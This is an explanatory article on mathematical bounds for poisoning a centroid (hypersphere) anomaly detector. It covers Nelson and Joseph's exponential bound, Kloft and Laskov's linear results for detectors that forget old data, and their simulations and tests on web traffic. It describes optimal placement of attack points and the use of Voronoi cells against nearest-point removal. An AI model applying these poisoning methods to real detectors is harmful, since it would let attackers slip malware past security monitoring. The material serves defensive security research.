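# Nelson and Joseph's bound on poisoning a hypersphere outlier detector

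## The detector, the attacker and the origin of the question

In 2006 Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, proved a lower bound on the number of malicious data points an attacker must feed to a simple anomaly detector before it accepts something it should reject. If the detector never discards old data, that number grows exponentially with how far the attacker has to move the detector.

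In a poisoning attack, an attacker feeds a learning system data chosen to make it learn something false, which he can do without breaking in. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes an attacker who has permission to "append" but not to "write". He cannot alter or delete the stored training data, but he can send new traffic to a machine that learns from whatever traffic it receives.

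### A sphere around the normal data

Anomaly detection means picking out data that do not resemble the rest. It suits problems where examples of the thing to be caught are scarce, or where new varieties keep turning up, because the detector can learn from normal examples alone. The detector only has to decide whether a new point falls where normal data are sparse. It could do this by estimating how probable every possible observation is and flagging the improbable ones, but Kloft and Laskov point out that this is more than the task requires and takes a great deal of data when each observation consists of many measurements.

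The hypersphere detector, or centroid detector, draws the region of normal data in about the simplest way there is. Each observation is a list of numbers, and so a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Training consists of taking the mean of the training points:

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

The detector accepts a new point x if its distance from this centre, ‖x − c‖, is at most a fixed radius R, and rejects it otherwise. The region of accepted points is a disc if each point has two measurements, a ball if it has three, and a hypersphere if it has more.

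Suppose a mail filter records how many files are attached to each message and how many messages its sender has sent in the past minute. The training data are four harmless messages at (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3). Their mean, (2, 2), is the centre, and the radius R is 2. All four training points pass because they lie about 1.4 from the centre. A new message at (3, 2) also passes, at distance 1. The filter rejects a message at (8, 2), which lies 6 from the centre.

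A disc is a crude shape for real data, but the method is not limited to discs. Kernel functions can compute distances from a mean as if the data had first been mapped into a space of many more dimensions, and a sphere in that space can correspond to a complicated region in the original one. Kloft and Laskov list uses in network intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and the analysis of jet engine vibration.

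### The virus detector behind the theorem

The question came out of work on a system for catching email viruses, which Nelson built at Berkeley with Joseph, Karl Chen, Steve Martin and Anil Sewani. He describes the system in his doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). Antivirus companies at the time wrote a signature for each new virus by hand after receiving a sample, and a fast virus could spread for hours or days before the signature arrived. The Berkeley system instead monitored outgoing mail, because its designers expected to recognize an infected machine by its pattern of sending email, whatever the virus.

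They reduced each message to seven numbers, among them the count of attached files, the rate at which the user was sending mail, and the variance in the length of recent messages. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary from normal examples only, then flagged unusual messages. The boundary is a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a flat plane, usually in a kernel space. By itself this detector raised too many false alarms to be usable, flagging between 16.5 and 18.5 percent of normal mail in tests against six viruses. The group therefore passed the flagged messages to a second classifier, trained on each user's habits and on known viruses. This cut false alarms to 1 percent or less, while the system missed between 2 and 4 percent of viral messages. A last module quarantined a computer when enough of its latest ten messages looked infected.

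Those figures are good, but they all rest on the assumption that nobody has tampered with the training data. Nelson says the group "never considered" that somebody might. He calls this an oversight, and it led to his first project on learning in the presence of an adversary.

Nelson analysed the hypersphere instead of the detector he had built, mainly because the hypersphere is easier to analyse. Simple arithmetic gives the effect of one more point on a mean, but the boundary of a support vector machine is the solution of an optimisation problem over the whole training set, and no comparably simple formula gives the effect of an extra point on it. Nelson hoped to extend the analysis to hyperplane classifiers, including the one-class support vector machine, but in November 2010 he reported that nobody had yet pursued this. At that date, therefore, the theorem did not cover the system that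 had prompted it, and designers of such systems could draw reassurance from it only by analogy.

The analysis first appeared in Nelson's master's thesis of December 2005, *Designing, Implementing, and Analyzing a System for Virus Detection*. A version followed in March 2006 as section 6 of a broader conference paper, *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), which cites the thesis for the mathematics and presents the hypersphere as an example that can be analyzed exactly, not as the state of the art. Nelson and Joseph's own paper, *Bounding an Attack's Complexity for a Simple Learning Model*, is from the First Workshop on Tackling Computer Systems Problems with Machine Learning Techniques (SysML). The workshop took place in Saint-Malo, France, on June 27, 2006, according to the list of past meetings kept for its successor, USENIX's *Workshop on Managing Systems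 via Log Analysis and Machine Learning Techniques (SLAML)*.

Later writers credit the analysis to different sources. Kloft and Laskov cite the workshop paper. In section 1.3.3 of his dissertation, Nelson credits the master's thesis, and his bibliography omits the workshop paper. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, a chapter of a textbook on adversarial learning, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) name both the thesis and the workshop paper as the first analysis. The account of the model and its proof given here is based on the conference paper and the dissertation, which present the same analysis, and not on the workshop paper.

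### What the attacker wants

The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular item, called the target, such as an infected email or a packet that exploits a flaw in a server. At the start, the detector correctly rejects it. Nelson measures the difficulty of changing this in radii. The target lies D radii beyond the surface of the sphere, so it is D + 1 radii from the centre. The attacker succeeds once he has moved the centre D radii towards the target, because the target then lies on the surface. In the mail example, the target at (8, 2) is 6 units from the centre, or three radii, so D is 2.

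The detector starts with N clean points. The attacker adds M points, spread over T rounds of retraining, and M measures his effort. The theorem relates M to D.

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems in three ways, and their terms have become standard in this literature. In a *causative* attack, the attacker influences the training data to change what the system learns. In an exploratory attack, he leaves the training alone and probes the finished detector for gaps. An attack is *targeted* if he cares about one point or a small set of points, and indiscriminate if any mistake of the right kind will do. In an *integrity* attack, harmful points pass as normal. In an availability attack, he tries to cause so many errors of every kind that the operator finds the system useless and may switch it off.

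Moving a hypersphere to cover a chosen point is a causative, targeted integrity attack. Targeting matters to the mathematics because a target given in advance fixes the value of D. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred exploits could choose the one nearest the surface, and the bound would then protect the defender only up to the distance of that exploit.

Barreno and colleagues also use "attack" for what the adversary does to the learner and "intrusion" for the harmful item itself. The distinction is useful because the poison may do no damage itself. In the mail example, it could be a series of unremarkable messages with slightly too many attachments.

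### The assumptions and whom they favour

The proof depends on five assumptions. Three of them help the defender and two help the attacker.

Retraining moves the centre but leaves the radius R fixed, which helps the defender. If the detector re-estimated R to cover, for example, 99 percent of its training data, an attacker who crowded points at the edge might make the sphere grow as well as move. Distances are measured in radii, so a smaller R also puts the target relatively farther away. In the mail example, reducing R to 1.5 still lets the four training messages pass, but the target is then four radii from the centre and D rises from 2 to 3. Barreno and colleagues therefore remark that a tightly fitted sphere is harder to poison, though a tight fit usually causes more false alarms.

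Retraining uses only points that the current detector has accepted as normal. Nelson calls this bootstrapping, and it helps the defender a great deal. Without it, the attacker could succeed with a single message at (22, 2), which would move the mean of the five points to (6, 2), exactly 2 away from the target, so the filter would accept the target. With bootstrapping, the filter rejects that message and excludes it from retraining. The furthest useful place for the attacker's first point is (4, 2), on the edge of the disc, where it shifts the centre by only 0.4.

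The detector also has infinite memory, meaning that a point stays in the training data for good once it has entered. This helps the defender in two ways. First, each new point is averaged with more points than the last, so the attacker's second message, placed on the edge of the shifted disc, moves the centre by 0.33, while the first moved it by 0.4. Second, the clean points keep pulling the mean back even after the disc has moved so far that it would no longer accept them. However, the detector also adapts more and more slowly to honest changes in the data, which Nelson concedes reduces its usefulness considerably. Kloft and Laskov dropped the assumption of infinite memory, and the number of points the attacker needs then became linear in the distance.

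The attacker knows everything about the detector, including the algorithm, the measurements it uses, where the centre is at any moment and how it will respond to retraining. He can therefore place every point to best effect and never wastes one by putting it outside the boundary.

Finally, the attacker supplies all the training data once the attack begins, so no honest mail pulls the centre back. Nelson describes this as unrealistic, and Barreno and colleagues suggest an extension in which new harmless data arrives at every round. The attacker can also put a point anywhere, even if no real object corresponds to it, as with his second message in the example, which would need 4.4 attached files.

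### Why the attacker should be so strong

Nelson granted the attacker powers that hardly anyone has because he wanted a lower bound on effort, meaning a number of points below which no attacker can succeed. The best-informed attacker has every move available to a less-informed one, so a bound proved for him holds for everyone. An attacker who must guess where the centre is can at best guess right and do equally well.

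There is also a practical argument. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system's safety should not depend on secrets that are unrealistic to keep. Kloft and Laskov think an anomaly detector's state is hard to keep secret, because anyone who can listen to the protected application's traffic can collect roughly the same harmless data the detector trained on and compute roughly the same centre.

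Nelson warns that we may learn little about realistic adversaries from analysing an all-powerful one, and that such an analysis may make the prospects for machine learning look worse than they are. This is less of a concern here because the result favoured the defender even against the strongest adversary.

The assumption that the attacker supplies all the new data needs a little more care than the one about knowledge. Harmless points that stay scattered around the original centre will on average pull the sphere back, so a real attacker then needs more points than the bound requires. But if harmless traffic drifts towards the target, as it might if users started sending larger numbers of attachments, it helps move the sphere in the direction the attacker wants. The bound then applies to the total number of new points from all sources, and the attacker's own contribution could be smaller.

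If a real attacker is weaker than the model's, the bound still holds, subject to the proviso about drift. But the proof also relies on assumptions that favour the defender. If a real detector admits unscreened points, lets its radius grow or discards old data, the proof no longer applies to it, and the attacker may succeed with far fewer points than the bound.

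## Why the number of attack points grows exponentially

With infinite memory, each point the attacker adds makes the next one less effective. The proof derives how far one round of retraining can move the centre, then the best way to divide a given number of points among the rounds.

### The best place for an attack point

The detector discards any point outside the current sphere, so the attacker must choose points inside it or on its surface. To bring the target onto the surface, he must move the centre at least D radii in the direction of the straight line from the centre to the target. Moving it sideways doesn't help. The centre is the mean of the data, so a new point pulls it towards the target in proportion to how far ahead of the centre the point lies in that direction. The furthest acceptable point in that direction is where the line crosses the surface, one radius from the centre,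 so he should put every point of the round there.

In the mail filter, this spot is (4, 2) in the first round, and it moves forward with the centre after each retraining. The attacker never has to choose a worse spot now to get a better one later, because the gain from a round depends on the numbers of old and new points, not on the centre's position. The attack therefore follows a single line however many measurements the detector uses, so the number of dimensions does not appear in the bound.

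### How far one round moves the centre

Let Mₜ be the total number of points in the training data after round t, counting the clean ones. Then M₀ = N, and the total after the last round is N + M. In round t the attacker adds Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁ points, all of them one radius ahead of the centre. The Mₜ₋₁ older points have their mean at the centre. The new mean is the weighted average of those two positions, so the centre moves forward by

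(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) / Mₜ = 1 − Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ radii.

The distance the centre moves in a round, measured in radii, is the fraction of the training data that is new. With four clean messages in the mail filter, the attacker's first message moves the centre by 1/5 of a radius and his second by 1/6, for a total of 0.37 radii. If he sent both in the same round, they would move it by only 2/6, or 0.33 radii, because the second message would have to be on the edge of the original disc instead of the shifted one.

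Adding up the rounds gives the total displacement:

D = (1 − M₀/M₁) + (1 − M₁/M₂) + (1 − M₂/M₃) + …

with one bracket for each of the T rounds. Every bracket is less than 1, because the old points never leave the data. D must therefore be smaller than T, however many points the attacker sends. If he gets only one round, a million points against 1,000 clean ones will move the centre by 0.999 radii, and no number of points will move it by a whole one.

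A big first batch also makes M₁ large, which increases the first bracket, but M₁ is the numerator of the fraction in the second bracket, so round two achieves less. Barreno and colleagues describe the early points as weighing the hypersphere down.

### The best division among rounds

Suppose the attacker has M points to spend over T rounds. He wants the sum of the ratios M₀/M₁, M₁/M₂ and so on to be as small as possible. He cannot shrink them all at will, because when he multiplies them together everything cancels except N/(N + M), and his budget fixes that. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. His best plan is therefore to multiply the size of the training data by the same factor in every round:

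Mₜ = N · ((N + M)/N)^(t/T)

Nelson states the same condition as Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ = Mₜ/Mₜ₊₁. Each ratio now equals (N/(N + M))^(1/T), and the largest possible displacement is

D = T · [1 − (N/(N + M))^(1/T)].

Solving for M gives the number of points that a displacement of D requires:

M ≥ N · [(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

This is an inequality because the ideal plan may include a fraction of a point. The attacker can only send whole points, and rounding to them can't improve on that plan.

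The plan sometimes comes out in whole numbers, as it does when N = 1,000, D = 2 and T = 3. The training data should triple in each round, from 1,000 to 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 points, so the attacker sends batches of 2,000, 6,000 and 18,000. Each batch moves the centre by two thirds of a radius, so the total is exactly 2. Splitting the same 26,000 points into three equal batches would move the centre by 0.90 radii in the first round but only 0.32 in the last, for a total of 1.69, which is short of the target.

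More rounds make the attack cheaper, but only up to a point. Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), the term (1 − D/T)^(−T) is never less than e^D, and it approaches e^D as T grows. Whatever the number of rounds, then,

M ≥ N · (e^D − 1).

The number of attack points grows exponentially because the growth compounds. To move the centre by a hundredth of a radius, the attacker has to enlarge the training data by about 1 percent of its current size, including the attack points already sent. A hundred such steps move the centre a full radius and multiply the data by about e (2.72), and each further radius multiplies it by the same factor. Kloft and Laskov later proved the same limit in a different way.

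### Blocks over the edge of a table

Nelson showed that dividing the attack points among the rounds is equivalent to stacking blocks to reach as far as possible over an edge without toppling. In the best stack with one block on each level, the centre of mass of everything above a block lies exactly over that block's outer edge.

If each block has length 2R and we build the stack from the top down, the middle of each new block lies a distance R behind the centre of mass of the blocks it carries, on the side towards the table. Adding the new block therefore moves the stack's centre of mass towards the table by R times that block's share of the total mass, which is the displacement formula again. Each block corresponds to a round of retraining, its mass to the number of attack points in that round, and half its length to the radius of the sphere. The clean data correspond to a weight of mass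 N on the outer tip of the top block. The centre of mass starts at that tip and must end above the edge of the table, so the overhang equals the distance the attacker has moved the centre of the sphere.

The textbook puzzle uses identical blocks and no extra weight. *Maximum Overhang* (Paterson, Peres and colleagues, 2007) gives the reach of n blocks of length 1 as half of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or roughly half the natural logarithm of n. Such a stack can reach any distance, but the number of blocks needed grows exponentially with the reach. In Nelson's version, the builder also chooses the masses. The best stack for the three-round attack on 1,000 clean points has blocks of mass 2,000, 6,000 and 18,000 from top to bottom.

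Builders can make the overhang grow faster than logarithmically if they may put several blocks on a level and use some as counterweights. *Overhang* (2007) describes stacks whose reach grows with the cube root of the number of blocks, which is exponentially better. The attacker can't use counterweights, because the detector compares every new point with a single centre, the mean of all the data, and a point placed behind that centre would only pull it backwards.

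### The bound in numbers

The following table gives the smallest number of attack points, rounded up, that the bound allows against a detector with 1,000 clean points.

| Displacement D | At most 3 rounds | At most 5 rounds | At most 10 rounds | No limit on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 728 | 694 | 671 | 649 |
| 1 | 2,375 | 2,052 | 1,868 | 1,719 |
| 2 | 26,000 | 11,861 | 8,314 | 6,390 |
| 3 | impossible | 96,657 | 34,402 | 19,086 |
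| 5 | impossible | impossible | 1,023,000 | 147,414 |

An attacker limited to three rounds of retraining needs 12 percent more points than one with no limit if the target is half a radius outside the sphere, and four times as many if it is two radii outside. Retraining once a month instead of once a day therefore makes attacks on distant targets considerably harder, provided the attacker cannot wait for years. Kloft and Laskov remark that a cap on the number of updates does not remove the exponential growth. The cap makes the growth steeper, since the required number of points goes to infinity as D approaches T.

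The best plan that an attacker in no hurry can actually carry out is to send one point per round. Against 1,000 clean points, this moves the centre by 1/1,001 + 1/1,002 + … radii, so he needs 6,393 points to move it two radii, while the bound is 6,390. The bound is therefore very close to the number of points the best attack needs when the detector has plenty of clean data. It is looser for the mail filter, which has only four clean messages. There the bound is 26 and the attacker needs 29.

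The defender can force the attacker to use more points by starting with more clean data or by fitting the sphere more tightly. The number of attack points required is proportional to N, so doubling the clean data doubles it. Tightening the sphere increases the exponent. Shrinking the mail filter's radius to 1.5 raises D to 3 and lifts the bound from 26 messages to 77, the same gain as tripling the number of clean messages.

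The exponential matters little for targets close to the surface. When D is small, e^D − 1 is close to D, so the bound is only slightly more than N times D. With 1,000 clean points, a target a tenth of a radius outside the sphere requires at least 106 attack points. Any protection the detector has at that range comes almost entirely from the number of clean points.

Nelson's dissertation gives the limit as N(exp(D/R) − 1), but the division by R is a slip of notation, because the dissertation describes D as a number of radii already. In the mail filter, where R = 2 and D = 2, the printed formula gives only 7 messages. Seven messages sent one at a time move the centre by 0.94 radii, less than half of what the attacker needs. The printed formula's result would also change with the units of measurement, which cannot affect how hard the detector is to poison. Barreno and colleagues define the relative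 displacement as distance divided by radius and write e^D, which agrees with the proof.

### A detector that starts without clean data

Barreno and colleagues first derive the bound for a detector that starts with its sphere in the right place but has no clean data. The attacker places the first point one radius from the centre. That point is then the entire training set, so the centre moves the full radius to reach it.

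After that, his own first point weighs the sphere down just as a single clean point would. He has T − 1 rounds left in which to cover D − 1 radii, and the earlier argument with N = 1 gives

M ≥ [(T − 1)/(T − D)]^(T − 1),

where M includes the first point. As T grows, this falls towards e^(D − 1). Barreno and colleagues say that it decreases exponentially with the number of rounds, but that overstates the reward for patience. For D = 2 the bound is 4 with three rounds, 2.87 with 11 and 2.73 with 101, against a limit of 2.72. Ten times as many rounds thus cut the excess over the limit only about tenfold.

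If the attacker has the time, he again does best to send one point per round. His M points then move the centre by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M radii, the same sum as in the puzzle with identical blocks. Four attack points move the centre just over two radii, which is as far as four blocks of length 2R can reach beyond the table.

| Displacement D | Limit of the bound, e^(D − 1) | Points needed at one per round |
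|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 11 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 31 |
| 5 | 54.6 | 83 |

The number of attack points actually needed is about one and a half times the bound throughout. The ideal plan would enlarge the data by a tiny percentage in each round, which is impossible when the data consist of one or two points and the attacker can only add whole points. With 1,000 clean points, adding one enlarges the data by only 0.1%, so the gap nearly disappears.

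For D ≤ 1 the formula gives a lower bound no greater than 1, which is true but useless because any attack takes at least one point. Barreno and colleagues regard this as an apparent deficiency, because the attacker's target may well lie near the boundary, and they attribute it to the assumption that he controls all the data. The bound is still correct under that assumption, because one point is enough to move an empty detector by a whole radius. To fix the problem, they add N clean points to the model. With N = 1,000, moving the centre half a radius takes at least 649 attack points instead of one.

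### A lower bound for one detector and one policy

If the theorem's assumptions hold, an attacker needs at least N(e^D − 1) new points to move the detector by D radii. This does not make the attack impractical. With 1,000 clean points, a target one radius outside the sphere takes 1,719 new points, and a script can send that many emails in an afternoon. Whether the exponential growth matters depends on how far real viruses or exploits lie from normal data, which the theorem does not establish. An attacker who disguises his virus so that it lies two radii outside the sphere instead of three needs about two thirds fewer points.

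Nelson took the bound as a positive result, showing that "trimmed means are hard to poison as they accumulate training data". A trimmed mean is an average that leaves out extreme values, and here bootstrapping retraining does the trimming. Trimming limits how far ahead of the centre a point can lie, which caps the gain from any round at one radius. The exponential growth comes from accumulating data, so the proof holds only for a mean that keeps every point it accepts.

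The bound also limits how quickly the detector adapts to honest change. If the users of the mail system gradually change their habits by two radii, a filter trained on 1,000 old messages needs at least 6,390 new ones before its centre has moved that far. If they change abruptly, the filter rejects the new mail and never trains on it, so it does not adapt. An operator whose traffic changes from month to month therefore has good reason to let the detector discard old points, which stops the compound growth in the proof.

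## What changes when the detector forgets old data

The main objection to infinite memory is that the detector adapts slowly to legitimate changes in the data. Suppose a mail filter has accepted 100,000 messages when its users' habits shift by half a radius, a small enough change that the filter still accepts their mail. The next 1,000 messages move the centre only about 1 percent of the way to the new habits.

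Nelson counted the theorem as a positive result in 2010 but conceded that his model "lacked a realistic policy for retraining". Kloft and Laskov do not dispute the proof but are harsher, calling the exponential bound "unfortunately not quite useful". They object that a detector that keeps learning is supposed to adapt to its surroundings. Network traffic changes with the time of day, for example, and a computer's system calls change with the programs it is running. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), they therefore asked whether the protection remains when the detector keeps only a fixed amount of data.

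Nelson credited them with more realistic retraining policies. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues later devoted a section of *Adversarial Machine Learning* to replacing old data, and thanked Kloft for proofreading the chapter.

### A shorter proof of the exponential bound

Kloft and Laskov kept most of Nelson's model, including the all-knowing attacker, the screening of new points and the fixed radius. They justify the fixed radius by arguing that operators usually set it by hand after looking at the alarms it causes.

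They changed the timing. Their detector retrains after every point it accepts, so the attacker has no batches to plan, and this makes the proof of the infinite-memory bound much shorter. After M points, each placed one radius ahead of the centre as before, the total displacement is

D = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M).

This is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … taken up to N + M, minus the same sum taken up to N. Such a sum exceeds the natural logarithm of its last denominator by an amount that shrinks as the sum gets longer. The excess is therefore smaller in the longer sum than in the shorter one, and the difference between the two sums is at most the difference between the logarithms:

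D ≤ ln(N + M) − ln N = ln(1 + M/N).

Solving for M gives M ≥ N(e^D − 1), the limit Nelson reached by optimising over rounds. The bound also covers an attacker who sends his points in batches, since batching never helps him. However, the shorter proof does not give the sharper bound for an attacker limited to a few rounds.

The printed proof contains a small error, which remains in the 2012 published version. Its formula for a single step gives the first attack point a weight of 1/N instead of 1/(N + 1). The sum that follows uses the correct weights, so the theorem still holds.

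### Four ways to forget

A detector with a finite window of size n always averages over n points. When it accepts a new point x it removes an old one, and the centre moves by (x − old point)/n. Kloft and Laskov consider four rules for choosing what to remove:

- Remove the oldest point.
- Remove a point at random.
- Remove the point nearest to the new one.
- Remove the mean itself, which they call "average-out".

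When the detector removes the mean, it subtracts one nth of the current centre and adds one nth of the new point, so it only has to store the centre. This does not delete any observation completely. Each new point multiplies the weight of all earlier observations by 1 − 1/n, so after n new points an old observation has about 37 percent of its original weight.

Forgetting old data with a sliding window lets the detector adapt. It isn't needed to save storage, because even a detector with infinite memory can store just the centre and a count of the points so far. If the mail filter in the earlier example had a window of 1,000 messages and removed the oldest each time a new one arrived, 1,000 messages reflecting the new habits would replace all its training data and close the whole gap.

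### From exponential to linear

The attacker benefits from the same flexibility. Suppose the detector removes the mean, and he places each point one radius ahead of the centre as before. The new point and the thing it replaces are then exactly one radius apart, so the centre moves forward by 1/n radii. His next point does the same, because the window still holds n points' worth of data. After M points,

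D = M/n.

Under this formula, every attack point moves the centre the same distance. Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector of this kind "cannot be considered secure" against an attacker who supplies all the new data.

If the detector removes a random point, the attacker's expected displacement after M points is again M/n. He gains less than 1/n if the removed point lies ahead of the centre and more if it lies behind, but its average position is the centre, so his expected gain per point is 1/n.

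Kloft and Laskov give no separate formula for removing the oldest point. They observe that the attacker knows in advance which point will go, as he does when the detector removes the mean, and that the same pessimistic conclusion follows. This rule is worse for the defender than removing the mean. Once attack points fill the window, the oldest of them lies about one radius behind the current centre, because the sphere has moved past it. Each new point goes in one radius ahead, so replacing the oldest point moves the centre forward by about 2/n radii instead of 1/n.

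The table compares detectors that start with 1,000 clean points. The figures for removing the oldest point are approximate averages, assuming that the clean points arrived in no particular order.

| Displacement D | Infinite memory, at least | Window, mean removed | Window, oldest removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 410 |
| 1 | 1,719 | 1,000 | 690 |
| 2 | 6,390 | 2,000 | 1,160 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,670 |
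| 5 | 147,414 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

Forgetting makes little difference for a target just outside the sphere, but at five radii it cuts the attacker's work by a factor of about 29 if the detector removes the mean, and about 55 if it removes the oldest point.

As a compromise, Kloft and Laskov suggest a large window, since doubling n doubles the number of attack points required, though it also halves the speed at which the detector can follow honest change. A reasonable window size depends on the traffic. The web server they recorded for their experiments received 145,069 requests in ten days, so a window of 1,000 would cover less than two hours. A window covering a full day, which would include the daily cycle, would hold about 14,500 requests. An attacker would then need about 72,500 requests to move the centre five radii if the detector removed the mean. That is considerably more than the 5,000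 needed with a window of 1,000, but the number still grows only in proportion to the distance.

### Why removing the nearest point seems safer

The remaining rule looks like a good defence. If an attacker sends many similar points, they should mostly replace one another, while the clean points on the far side of the sphere stay in the window and limit how far the centre moves.

In the mail filter example from the earlier sections, the four clean messages are at (1, 1), (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 3), the radius is 2 and the attacker's target is at (8, 2). His first message, at (4, 2), is equally close to two clean messages. If the filter removes the one at (3, 1), the centre moves 0.25 units towards the target, half of what he would gain if the filter removed a point at the mean. If he again aims for the leading edge, his second message replaces his first, and he gains only about 0.06 units.

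But the attacker can aim away from the leading edge, and where he puts a message also determines which old message the filter removes. A message at (2.8, 0.5) is still inside the sphere, and its nearest neighbour is the clean message at (1, 1), far at the back. Replacing that clean message with the new one moves the centre forward by 0.45 units, almost the 0.5 he would gain from a filter that removes the mean.

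Each point in the window has a Voronoi cell, the region closer to it than to any other point in the window. A new point anywhere in that cell removes the existing point. The attacker looks for the cell where he can place a new point furthest ahead of the point it removes while staying inside the sphere. The rule therefore protects the detector only if the cells are small.

The size of the cells depends on the number of dimensions. Kloft and Laskov roughly estimate it by treating the cells as n equal balls that fill the sphere. Each ball then has 1/n of the sphere's volume, so in d dimensions its radius is n^(−1/d) times R. With 100 points, this is a tenth of R in two dimensions, 0.56 R in eight and 0.95 R in a hundred. If an attack point can advance by about one cell radius, it moves the centre by n^(−1/d)/n radii. This step depends on the window size and the number of dimensions, which stay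 fixed during the attack, so progress should be linear. In high dimensions it should also be nearly as fast as when the detector removes the mean.

This argument is about typical cells, and the actual geometry is too complicated for an exact formula. The defender also benefits if the sphere moves so far that a clean point's cell lies wholly outside it, because no acceptable new point can then remove that clean point, and it holds the centre back permanently. An attacker therefore has to remove such points while their cells still overlap the sphere.

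### The simulation

Kloft and Laskov therefore tested the rule by simulation. They drew 100 clean points from a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, and set the radius so that the detector rejected at most 0.1 percent of harmless points. They picked a random direction and added 500 attack points, each chosen to move the centre as far as possible in that step. They repeated this in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions and averaged the results over 10 runs.

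The centre advanced linearly in every case, and faster in higher dimensions. In low dimensions its total displacement was comparable to the infinite-memory bound, which is 1.79 radii for 500 attack points against 100 clean ones. In high dimensions it moved further than the 5 radii it would have covered if the detector had removed the mean. The equal-ball estimate cannot explain this result because it limits each step to 1/n. A real cell can extend further in front of its data point than behind it, and the attacker picks the most favourable cell each time.

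The speed increased roughly with the logarithm of the number of dimensions and levelled off once there were more dimensions than training points. Extra dimensions stop helping because, as Kloft and Laskov proved, the attacker can always build a best point from the training points and the direction of the target, so directions unrelated to either don't help him.

The simulated attacker looked only one step ahead. Kloft and Laskov showed that this is the best long-run plan against a detector that removes the mean, but could not show the same for one that removes the nearest point. A more carefully planned sequence might work better, so the simulation may understate the danger. But it used a symmetrical Gaussian cloud, which is a convenient test case, and real data may be harder to exploit.

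### The test on web traffic

For a more realistic test, Kloft and Laskov used requests to a web server at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. Their harmless data was a random subset of 2,950 requests, and their targets came from 20 classes of exploit in Metasploit, a security-testing toolkit. They described each request by the three-byte sequences in it, which gives a space of about 16.8 million dimensions. But about 250 directions accounted for 99 percent of the variation in samples of 1,000 requests. That is still enough for the theory to predict a fast attack.

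The detector trained on 250 harmless requests, with the radius again set for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and removed the nearest point each time. Kloft and Laskov took one example from each class of exploit and ran a poisoning attack until the detector accepted it. All 20 attacks succeeded, after replacing a number of points equal to between 2 and 35 percent of the initial training data, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. (Their first draft, from February 2010, gave the range as 0 to 35 percent.)

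In a straight-line fit to the 20 results, the centre moved at about half the speed predicted for a detector that removes the mean. Kloft and Laskov wrote in that draft that this "somewhat contradicts our expectation", because they had expected roughly the full speed with so many effective dimensions. They attributed the shortfall to approximations in turning ideal attack points into real web requests, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

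The experiment shows that poisoning can work on real traffic with few requests. It is much weaker evidence of how much forgetting old data helps an attacker, because the exploits lay so close to the sphere. Moving the centre of 250 points by 0.18 radii, about as far as any of these attacks required, ideally takes 45 attack points if the detector removes the mean and 50 if it has infinite memory. Kloft and Laskov note that the infinite-memory curve is almost straight over such short distances. An operator facing these exploits would have gained little by keeping all the old data.

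The attacker in this test also supplied every new request, whereas on a working server harmless ones would have kept arriving.

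## What changes when the attacker supplies only part of the data

Honest requests that arrive during an attack pull the centre back towards its original position, and the pull gets stronger the further the centre has moved. An attacker with a fixed share of the traffic therefore cannot move the centre past the distance at which honest requests cancel his progress, however long the attack lasts.

### The ceiling on displacement

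Kloft and Laskov calculated this distance for a detector with a finite window of n points that removes the mean at each update. Each incoming point comes from the attacker with probability ν and otherwise from an honest source. Honest points scatter around the original centre, and the detector accepts them all.

Suppose the centre has already moved D radii. An attack point, placed one radius ahead as before, moves it forward by 1/n. An honest point lies on average at the original centre, D radii behind, so it moves the centre back by D/n on average. The expected change per incoming point is therefore

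[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n.

This is positive while D is small and falls to zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). The expected displacement rises towards that value and never exceeds it:

E(D) ≤ ν/(1 − ν).

The attacker can move the centre by at most as many radii as there are attack points per honest point. With 5 percent of the traffic, that is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053 radii, and with half the traffic it is one radius. Reaching the mail filter's target, two radii outside the disc, would take two attack messages for every honest one.

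The table shows how long an attack takes on average if the target is 0.179 radii outside the sphere and the window holds 1,000 points.

| Attacker's share | Ceiling in radii | Incoming points needed | Attack points among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 179 | 179 |
| 50% | 1 | 394 | 197 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1,573 | 315 |
| 16% | 0.190 | 3,343 | 535 |
| 15% | 0.176 | out of reach | out of reach |

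Under the exponential bound, an attacker can reach any target if he sends enough points. Here an attacker who supplies 15 percent of the traffic fails on average, even if he sends points forever. Kloft and Laskov call this "a much stronger security guarantee" than the exponential bound. But the exponential bound allows the attacker to supply all the data, and the limit on displacement does not hold against such an attacker.

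The ceiling also exists when the detector never forgets old data. As data accumulates, each new attack point and each new normal point moves the centre less, but both effects shrink in the same proportion, so they still balance at the same distance.

Kloft and Laskov checked the formula by simulating 500,000 incoming points in two dimensions, with a window of 100,000 and the attacker supplying 5 percent of the points. The average of ten runs followed the predicted curve closely. This confirms the algebra but doesn't test the assumptions, because the simulated data satisfied all of them by construction.

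### When the detector rejects honest points

The calculation assumes that every honest point enters the training data, even when the sphere has moved so far that the detector would reject the point. In their technical report of February 2010, Kloft and Laskov call this assumption "rather artificial". It favours the defender, because the honest points that a displaced sphere would reject are the ones furthest behind it, and those would pull it back the most.

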